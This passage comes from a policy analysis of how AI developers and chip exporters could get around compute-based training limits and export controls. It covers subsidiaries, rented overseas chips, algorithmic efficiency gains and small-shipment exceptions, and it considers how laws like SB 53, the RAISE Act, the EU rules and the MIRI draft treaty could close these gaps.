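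A fifth subsidiary would add nothing in this example, because the cluster is already in use all year. The group would need more chips to use more allowances, and under the MIRI draft, more than sixteen H100s working on one model would have to be in a monitored facility. Extra companies are therefore a much bigger problem for a regime that doesn't limit hardware.

### Whose training do existing laws count?

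*California SB 53* (2025) treats two companies as affiliates if one controls the other or a third controls both, directly or through intermediaries. A frontier developer counts as large, and must publish a safety framework, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.

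The law has no matching clause for computing. If five affiliates each put 3 × 10^25 operations into the same model, the total of 1.5 × 10^26 is above the threshold. But the threshold applies to the computing that each person has used or intends to use, and none of the five exceeds it alone. California could argue that the parent initiated the training and used its subsidiaries' computing as its own. A court might well agree, but the text does not settle the question.

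Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York now uses the same revenue test. But the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", whereas SB 53 does not define the word. New York could use this phrase to treat five subsidiaries, or two unrelated partners, as one developer and add their computing together. No court has tested that reading because the law is not yet in force.

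New York also requires large, privately held developers to list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company or did in the previous five years, which would reveal the former parent of a spin-off. But a spin-off that had no revenue last year and has no controlling owner doesn't count as a large developer, so it files nothing, regardless of how much its investors gave it to spend on chips.

Under the EU guidelines, if one company commissions a model from another and puts it on the market, the European Commission considers the first company the provider, whether or not it owns the second. This rule covers contractors, which an ownership test would miss. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. In a project like Covenant-72B, where the group of participants changes, the organizers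 would probably be responsible and the participants would have no duties.

The table applies the three sets of rules to several ways of sharing work on one model. Some entries are readings of untested text.

| Who continues the training | California | New York | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary | Adds revenue, not clearly computing | Could add both | Counts as the parent's work if done on its behalf |
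| A paid contractor | Unclear | Could add its computing to the client's | Counts as the client's work |
| A spin-off with no common owner | Separate | Together only if acting in concert | One-third test, unless it acts for the old parent |
| A stranger using open weights | Separate | Separate | One-third test |

A spin-off is a difficult case because there may be little evidence that it is cooperating with its former parent. If the parent pays for the work, there is a contract to find. But the parent could instead release its weights openly, knowing that the spin-off will continue the training. The Commission suggests control over the weights as one factor in deciding who modified a model. This helps when a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's servers, but not when the weights are open, because everyone who downloads them has full control of a copy.

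Unrelated companies can contribute to the same model's training without cooperating. Cursor built Composer 2 on weights that Moonshot AI had released, so companies in two countries each supplied a large part of one model's training. Holding Moonshot responsible for whatever people later do with its weights would amount to a ban on open release. It is more reasonable to hold the company that continues the training responsible for the total compute, because it chooses to train further and can find out what it is building on. That works only if the original developer publishes how much compute it used.

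New York's RAISE Act also has a gap that partners could exploit. It exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research. A university could pre-train a model as research and a company could then continue training it, and the Act has no provision for adding the university's computing to the company's. A pause with a similar exemption would need a clause that ends the exemption once the weights leave the university.

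### Which state has to act?

The MIRI draft binds states rather than companies. Under Article IV, each member state must not train above the thresholds or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The draft doesn't define jurisdiction. This hardly matters for a company whose offices, staff and chips are all in one member state, but a developer can spread them across several countries.

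A subsidiary in another member state is fairly easy to deal with. The host state has the same duties as the parent's home state, and any large cluster there is monitored. The danger comes from small runs. If the parent and its four subsidiaries were in five different member states, and each state had its own national allowance, every authority would see a fifth of the training and find it lawful. Only a body that receives figures from all five states could add them up. The coalition's technical body could do this, but it receives no reports on runs in the free band.

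A subsidiary in a state outside the agreement is harder to regulate, because its host state has made no commitments. The parent's home state can regulate the parent, but a lawyer could argue that a company registered and operating abroad is outside the home state's jurisdiction. The general duty in Article I helps somewhat, since the parent would presumably be directing the work from home.

The draft handles this problem better for research than for training. Article VIII forbids states to assist banned research by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing chips. Scher and colleagues wrote this list for cases where a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, so that each state is responsible for its own part. Article IV, which covers training, has no such list. Adding one would oblige a parent company's home state to stop the company from funding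 or supervising a subsidiary's banned training, wherever the subsidiary is registered.

In the reverse case, a company from outside the agreement rents chips inside it. The chips are still monitored, so inspectors could stop a prohibited run no matter who ordered it. For that reason, Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent chips, but they suggest that the coalition could ban this if necessary, along with outsiders' access to AI models over the internet.

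The remaining case is a developer in an outside state that has its own chips. The draft tries to prevent this by allowing only members to own such chips and presuming that requests to sell any to outsiders will be refused. If that fails, members can turn to trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort to sabotage or military action. No inspector would be present, so the coalition would depend on intelligence to know what the developer was training.

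### Training on rented chips in third countries

Chinese companies' use of American chips in Southeast Asia gives some idea of how developers respond when a rule regulates the wrong activity. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but export controls were written to cover shipments, and a company that rents a chip in Malaysia receives no shipment.

The best-documented supplier is Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), it provides Chinese companies with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. American authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips into China, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote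 access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) calls the rental business a loophole in existing restrictions.

Of the two allegations, secretly moving chips into China resembles concealment, because it would break the existing rules. Renting them out from Malaysia is closer to structuring. It mostly didn't break the rules, so better enforcement alone couldn't have stopped it. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but a general rule on remote access followed only in November 2026.

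Megaspeed was part of a larger market. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that month that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to secure capacity abroad before Congress could cut them off. These accounts cover access to chips more than results, so they are weak evidence of how far rented chips advanced any particular model. They do show that developers will move their computing across borders when the rules make it worthwhile.

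American policy on remote access has changed several times this year.

| Measure | What it attaches to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licence rule of November 2023 | Headquarters of the chip buyer | In force |
| Licence conditions of January 2026 | Remote users of chips sold to China and Macau | Final rule |
| Remote access rule of November 2026 | End users of overseas data centres | In force, interim |
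| Remote Access Security Act | Remote access itself | Passed the House |
| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports by cloud providers | Introduced in June 2026 |

The November rule took effect on the day it was issued. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also need to meet more licensing requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having a higher risk of diversion. Slashdot's *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a Forbes report that this is an interim rule. The headline may be premature, because although the authorities will know whom to investigate, somebody still has to check that the named customer is the real one.

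Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would go further and bring remote access under export controls by statute. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, on the danger of adversaries "renting what they can't buy". But his bill is milder than Lawler's. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, and a provider that profits from a large customer has an obvious reason not to report it.

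### Following the headquarters or the chips

A rule can apply to a company based on where it or its parent is headquartered. Since November 2023, American exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirmed in May 2026 that this applies wherever the buyer is located. A similar rule for training would count the four subsidiaries with their parent, whatever country they were in.

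It would not count them after a sale, and it did not cover Megaspeed's customers, who were renting from a Singaporean company. A headquarters rule also depends on ownership records that many countries don't publish, and it treats every subsidiary alike, so a Chinese-owned hospital in Malaysia buying advanced chips to read scans would need the same licence as a frontier laboratory. The Bureau's related rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies proved hard to sustain, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year.

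Alternatively, a rule can be based on where the chips are, because developers can set up new companies much more easily than new data centres. The MIRI draft tracks each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, where inspectors check what it is used for, whoever the customer is. The November rule also moves in this direction by attaching duties to the place where the chips are.

The burden falls on everyone else who uses those chips, because a data centre has to know its customers and reveal something about their work, even though the great majority are doing nothing wrong. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a buyer to screen its remote users. The licence application must list any who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or who have a parent company there.

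Washington can also impose such conditions only on technology it controls, and Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging chip industry. This limit would matter less in a pause that both governments had joined, because each could control its own suppliers. A pause should probably rely mainly on rules that follow the chips to stop prohibited training, and use rules based on a company's headquarters to determine which company pays the fine.

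### Recognition and trade conditions

Countries that run a pause together could recognize each other's approvals, so that a company licensed in one doesn't have to apply again in another. California and New York already have a small version of this for incident reports. Each may designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with the state's standard by following the federal one. A developer that fails to meet the federal standard violates state law, and the state must withdraw the designation if the federal standard becomes too weak. New York also requires copies of the federal reports.

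The last condition would be essential in a pause. Recognizing each other's permits saves states duplicate work, but it also gives developers a reason to apply wherever the authority is most lenient, and the other states can notice this if they receive a copy. States would also have to count the compute already used to train a model when its weights cross a border. If each country recognized the others' permits but started its own count at zero, a developer could get a new allowance by moving the model.

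The MIRI draft avoids lenient authorities by having American and Chinese inspectors approve every monitored run in every member state. This is safer, but other members would have to let foreign inspectors veto their companies' work.

Trade is the main tool for dealing with states outside an agreement. The United States tried a version of this in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule offered advanced chips to destinations willing to accept safety and security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Hogan Lovells lists 18 favoured destinations, including the United States itself. For certain sales, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside those destinations. If the sales totalled more than 253 million units of processing performance, about 16,000 H100s,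 the Bureau of Industry and Security had to receive the promise before the chips were shipped.

The promise about renting anticipated the Megaspeed problem by almost two years. But most of the requirements were not due to begin until May 2025, and that month the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). So there is almost no evidence of how other countries would have responded.

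Trade conditions also tend to change with the rest of a country's trade policy. In January 2026 the Bureau moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government that gave up frontier training in return for chips would want better assurance that the terms would hold.

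### Do these rules reach too far into other countries' law?

Malaysia's government could reasonably object to much of this, because a data centre on its territory and under its laws has to tell Washington about a Chinese customer even though neither company is American. If every large power attached its own conditions to chips, a data centre might face conflicting duties, and local privacy law might forbid it to hand over information that a foreign regulator demands.

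One reply is that the data centre agreed to the conditions when it bought the chips, and can buy others if it dislikes them. This is less convincing when the conditions were imposed after the sale or no comparable chips are available. A stronger reply is that countries already regulate foreign companies that affect them. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before doing so.

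Under the EU's more restrained rules, a developer has no duties if it clearly excludes the Union market when it supplies its model abroad. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe anyway, that company becomes the provider, although it did none of the training. This is sensible for product safety, because the harm occurs where people use the product. But a pause is meant to stop the training itself, and a superintelligent system would endanger Europeans whether or not anyone sold it there.

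Cooperation avoids much of the conflict. American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites together with Singapore's police, so nobody had to override Singaporean law. A government may not even need to be a formal member of a treaty to accept inspections under it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not treated as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI.

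None of these replies covers a state that has refused to join and already has chips. In that case, Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Governments that doubt the threat are unlikely to accept this, and the objection is strongest against the draft's provision for seizing or destroying another country's chips. The draft is meant to make such cases rare by making membership attractive, since members can keep their chips, buy new ones with a presumption of approval and go on running existing models.

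## How capable can a model be if every step stays within the class limits?

Recent models suggest that a model trained within the limits need not be far weaker than the frontier, so these tactics could matter. Developers have come within months of the frontier using 2.5 to 10 times the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft's ban begins, and the compute needed to do this keeps falling.

### Single runs between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP

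The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table gives scores and compute estimates that Epoch AI published in May 2026. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
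| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Unknown | 159 |

DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute. A year later, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 13 points more than V3 with only 27 percent more compute. Less than six months after GPT-5 was released, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it, apparently with an eleventh of the compute, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

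The comparison makes the smaller models look somewhat more efficient than they are. Epoch AI's estimates leave out the computing used to generate synthetic data, and a developer that learned from a rival's model didn't have to supply the computing used to train that model.

For several newer models, the formula 6 × N × D gives a rough estimate of total training compute. All four models below are mixtures of experts, so N is the number of parameters that process each token.

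| Model | Parameters per token | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

In its report on the V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. V4-Flash used a quarter of V4-Pro's compute but matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two leading models of late 2025, on reasoning tasks when given more time to think. It did worse than V4-Pro on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks.

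V4.1-Flash followed three months later. According to DeepSeek (2026), before post-training it was about as good as V4-Pro at the same stage, with less than half the compute. The finished model matched closed frontier models on standard agent benchmarks but trailed much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. A.X K2, from South Korea, is the closest of the four to the draft's ceiling. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as competitive with leading open models.

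Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* puts the number of parameters it uses per token at 104 billion, so its training would have passed 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, half as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that Moonshot ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and ahead of every other model Moonshot tested. Frontier models have improved since then.

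All of these runs would be illegal under the MIRI draft. To estimate what a developer would lose by stopping at 10^24, one can use a relation from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, who analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure was the score y on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and they fitted

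ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + date effect + developer effect + remainder

where C is training compute. Reducing V4.1-Flash's compute from 4.3 × 10^24 to 10^24 would lower the left side by 0.5, which turns a score of 80 percent into 71. That is a noticeable loss, but the model would still be useful. The estimate is rough because the data end before most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

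### How fast does the required compute fall?

The compute needed for a given ability falls each year, and researchers call this fall "algorithmic progress". The name is slightly misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the fall may come from better training data.

The older estimate of threefold a year comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two other estimates of three- to fourfold. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared across the industry reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

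Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models ability as

ability = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b reflects the quality of algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The central estimates are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about 6. But k is hard to pin down, and estimates based on three different model families ranged from 1 to 50.

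MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each score on a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold per year by the median across scores, and about 60-fold by a weighted average. Estimates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which reflects how little data each line is based on.

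In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had driven the result. Removing them lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models reason for longer at run time, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. MIRI forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an interval from 2 to 50.

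MIRI's figures describe catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because a follower can learn from the stronger model and knows that the goal is achievable. During a pause, the catch-up rate helps estimate how soon a small permitted run could match the models that existed when the pause began, but it is little help in estimating how soon anyone could surpass them. A figure from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* may be more relevant to progress at the frontier. The company estimates that new designs and training recipes made K3 about 2.5 times more efficient than Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

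A cap on compute might itself slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, today's standard design, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. If that's right, developers held at 10^24 FLOP would miss the additional gains that come from scaling up. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating to 10^23. DeepSeek's 13-point gain at nearly constant compute shows that a cap alone would not stop progress.

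### What would a ban on algorithm research change?

The first row of this table uses the older estimate, and the last uses MIRI's forecast.

| Yearly fall in required compute | A 10^24 run two years from now, in today's FLOP | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 2 |
| 20-fold | 4 × 10^26 | 1.5 |

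The last column matters most for the MIRI draft, because nobody inspects runs below 10^22 FLOP. Those runs would reach the capability that now requires a prohibited run after four years at the threefold rate, or two years at the tenfold rate. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower both limits by the same factor, three or ten, every year.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research for restraint to last more than a few months. A perfectly effective research ban would keep the value of a 10^24 run where it was on the day the ban began. Inspectors could enforce the ban fairly directly in monitored runs by keeping newer algorithms off the list of approved techniques.

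Even within the class limits, developers could improve their models a good deal by adopting known methods. Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th percentile from the same company. A company could therefore bring its weaker projects up to the standard of its best ones without new research. Improvements to training data would also be hard to ban, since the work of cleaning text and writing exercises looks much like ordinary business.

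Barnett suggests that governments could track leading researchers and interview them about their work. This is feasible because few people can advance the frontier, but it would be much less effective if AI systems did the research. Barnett also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so any progress made while governments negotiate would remain available to every developer afterwards.

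### Can the savings be multiplied?

Suppose a rule limits all the training behind a model to 10^24 FLOP. Distillation saves a factor of ten, the upper estimate discussed earlier, and algorithms improve threefold a year for two years. Multiplying everything gives

10^24 × 10 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^25

in today's terms. That is more than the speculative estimate for GPT-5 and a little under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. So on these assumptions the developer would still fall short of today's largest runs, though not by much. If the rule limited each run separately, ten successive runs would take the developer well past them.

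Multiplying the savings probably counts some of them twice. When a company distils a good small model from a large one, compute estimates usually cover only the small model's training, so the saving shows up as algorithmic progress. This is a minor problem for the threefold estimate, which covers pre-training up to 2023 and probably includes little distillation, but a serious one for the newer estimates. Anyone who uses the tenfold rate should leave out the separate factor for distillation.

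The factor of ten is generous. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that the savings from distillation are several-fold across a broad range of abilities and larger only on narrow ones.

The true figure could also exceed 9 × 10^25, since tenfold algorithmic progress per year for two years gives 10^26 even without a separate allowance for distillation. If a research ban took effect today and held, a run would be worth its nominal 10^24, and distillation would add little because today's recipes already include it. The realistic range therefore covers about two orders of magnitude, and most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress.

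An experiment could narrow the uncertainty about how much the compute savings from newer training methods overlap with those from a strong teacher. Researchers would train one model with the methods of 2024 and one with those of 2026, then repeat both with a strong teacher. If the savings were independent, using the newest methods with a teacher would reduce compute by the product of the two separate factors, and if they overlapped, the reduction would be smaller. Researchers would have to train each version at several model sizes to convert scores into compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs about a million dollars, so 10^23 FLOP runs would cost roughly $100,000 each, which a government could easily afford.

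Developers could help by publishing which teacher models they used and how much compute went into post-training and synthetic data. The critic of MIRI's analysis predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, using only 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That date has passed, so researchers could use compute estimates for this year's small models to check whether a run well below the draft's ceiling can already match a strong model from late 2025.

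### Does less compute mean less risk?

Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argued that a compute limit is hard to circumvent because a developer who cuts compute to avoid it will generally get a less capable, and therefore less risky, model. Heim later developed the case for compute thresholds in a paper with Leonie Koessler. The argument about circumvention is strong if the architecture and algorithm are fixed, as it assumes. By the relation from Mertens and colleagues, cutting a run from 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP and changing nothing else would reduce a score of 80 percent to 32 percent.

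Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, objected in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind later argued that reasoning training, distillation, synthetic data and tools were weakening that relationship. They added that the usual compute count excludes reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and can take a lot of compute to build.

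In later evidence, the link between compute and performance depends on which models one looks at. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, but across all 809 models in their data, compute explained only 32 percent of the differences in scores. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold during the period they studied. Even at the frontier, the link now looks looser than in their data, since GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the compute, if the speculative estimate is right.

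Heim's argument has held up fairly well for laws that use compute to decide which models need a closer look. Companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute still tend to trail them, and Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can fully make up the difference. But Heim proposed thresholds only as a trigger for further scrutiny. Under a ban, the threshold has to be more reliable, because everything below it is supposed to be safe without anyone checking. The critics have the better case on bans, since developers keep getting more out of the same compute and a fixed limit doesn't adjust for that.

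### Have developers trained just below legal limits?

Chip makers have designed products to fall just below export limits, so developers might likewise keep training runs just below compute limits. This would show up as unusually many models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and unusually few just above.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) provides a useful baseline, although its purpose was to forecast how many models the thresholds would cover rather than to detect avoidance. In data from 2017 to 2023, developers as a group used about ten times as much compute on each successive size class, and the models in each class were ten times larger than those in the last, so the number of models per class was roughly constant. Without avoidance, one would therefore expect about as many models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 as between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25.

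Epoch AI's May data show little sign of avoidance. Models in the lower interval include Llama 3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, but all three came out in 2024, before the EU's duties applied. A denser group, between 3 and 5 × 10^24, includes models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai and OpenAI. A company trying to avoid the European threshold would have no reason to stop at half of it, so similar designs and limited access to chips are more likely explanations. GPT-5 is a third below the 10^26 limit, while Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are at least three times that limit.

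DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although it looks more suspicious because its pre-training comes to 97 percent of that figure. The European total also includes post-training, and another 3 × 10^23 FLOP would take the model over the threshold. DeepSeek used about twice that on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero.

This is a weak test. Most closed models released since the laws took effect have no public compute figure, and a company avoiding a threshold would have good reason not to publish one. The estimates are also imprecise. If they can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a run of 9 × 10^24 could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, which would make a cluster just below the limit hard to detect. There are also few models to count. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning knew of about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

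Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. With that many models, a cluster would be easier to see if the compute figures were reliable. A regulator could run the test properly if it collected exact compute totals from developers on both sides of a limit. Under the MIRI draft, the authority could do this around 10^24, where every permitted run needs an advance estimate, but not around 10^22, because it receives no reports on runs in the free band.

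## How have exporters exploited small-shipment exceptions, de minimis rules and shell companies?

Laws based on training compute are too new to have produced much evidence of how people avoid them, but export controls have a longer record. American exporters need a licence to send certain goods to certain countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on each application. Several licence exceptions let exporters ship without applying if the goods and the buyer meet stated conditions. These exceptions are class authorizations because the Bureau defines what it allows and the exporter judges whether a shipment fits.

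Exporters and their customers have worked around the controls by dividing orders, reducing the American share of a product, redesigning chips and buying through other companies. The Bureau has responded to all of these methods, some of them several times, and a rule-maker planning a pause can learn from the results.

### Orders divided into parcels

The Bureau's list of controlled goods has an entry for each type, and many entries carry a value limit. Exporters can send an order within that limit to most countries without a licence. If the limit for a type of sensor is $5,000 and a buyer wants $20,000 worth, four orders of $5,000 would each seem to fit the exception.

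Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), exporters may not present a large order as several small ones, or split it among shipments, to make it look eligible for the exception. Exporters and buyers also may not "structure or adjust orders" to meet the limits. The current text from the Bureau of Industry and Security bans any use of the exception to evade a licence requirement and gives split orders as an example.

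The regulation applies to the order as a whole, so the number of parcels doesn't matter. An exporter may send a qualifying $4,000 order in three boxes. A similar rule for training would let a laboratory stop and resume a run as often as it liked, provided the whole run stayed below the limit.

A rule on training should probably leave out the word "adjust" because it is too broad. Read literally, it covers a buyer who wants $5,500 worth of sensors but settles for $4,900 worth to stay within the rules, which is ordinary planning.

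Proving that someone structured an order can require evidence of intent, so the regulation adds a yearly ceiling that applies regardless of intent. Shipments to one consignee (the party that receives the goods) may total at most twelve times the value limit in a calendar year, or $60,000 for the sensors. The same ceiling applies to intermediate consignees, so shipments to five buyers through one forwarding agent would all count toward that agent's ceiling.

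If the value limit were the free band of the MIRI draft, such a ceiling would be 12 × 10^22, or 1.2 × 10^23, FLOP a year. Sixteen H100s would reach it in 88 days. A model trained on them would need a little over eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with two years if the chips ran without a break. If the ceiling applied to each cluster as well as each developer, four subsidiaries would get no extra compute by taking turns on their parent's chips.

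A yearly ceiling suits goods better than training, though, because the allowance resets every January while a model keeps what it learned the year before. A limit on each model's total training over its lifetime makes more sense.

The export ceiling also applies separately to each entry on the list. A buyer can lawfully receive $5,000 worth of goods under each of six entries in one order, which is harmless if the goods are unrelated. Separate allowances for medical, driving and general-purpose training would be riskier, because a developer could use all of them to train the same model.

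This exception is more useful as an example of how to draft a ban on splitting orders than as evidence that such bans deter anyone. Exporters don't have to apply to use it, so the Bureau would have to find split orders in trade records afterwards. The exception also matters little to the AI chip trade, because a single H100 costs several times $5,000.

### American parts below the limit

American export law reaches some products that foreign companies make with American parts. The de minimis rule exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up at most 25 percent of its value. For a few countries under the strictest controls, such as Iran, the limit is 10 percent. The calculation is

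counted share = value of controlled American content / value of the finished product

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a part usually counts toward the de minimis limit only if sending it to the product's destination would require a licence or certain licence exceptions. The share of a machine that counts can therefore vary by destination.

Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a testing machine for $200,000. The machine contains $30,000 worth of controlled American sensors and $60,000 worth of American motors and cables that need no licence. American parts make up 45 percent of its value, but only the sensors count toward the de minimis share, which is 30,000 / 200,000, or 15 percent. The factory can sell the machine to most countries without a US licence, but it would need one to sell to Iran.

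The factory could reach 10 percent by replacing $10,000 worth of the sensors with Japanese ones. It might also try to sell the machine with a $100,000 maintenance package and divide by the combined price of $300,000. Officials would probably reject that calculation, since the method relies on fair market values. But any rule based on a ratio, including the European one-third test for modified models, gives people a reason to enlarge the denominator.

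As with the testing machine, much of what goes into a distilled student model isn't counted. In the earlier teacher-student example, the whole project took 1.22 × 10^25 FLOP. The European rule counts 3.2 × 10^24 of that, or 26 percent, and only 10 percent if the developer publishes the synthetic data. The exemption is easier to defend for the machine, because anybody could buy its uncounted American parts without a licence, whereas many of the student's abilities may come from the uncounted teacher.

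### Zero thresholds and the foreign direct product rule

Some foreign-made goods have no de minimis allowance for American content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content* lists, among others, powerful computers that contain certain American semiconductors and are bound for particular countries. A single such chip brings the whole computer under American control. The Bureau took the same approach in its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. Covered American chips remain under control even after a foreign company has built them into its own servers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

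A zero threshold ends dilution, but it also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, however, a foreign-made item with no American parts can still fall under American law if its maker produced it directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. Advanced chip factories around the world use American equipment, so the rule covers many chips that never enter the United States.

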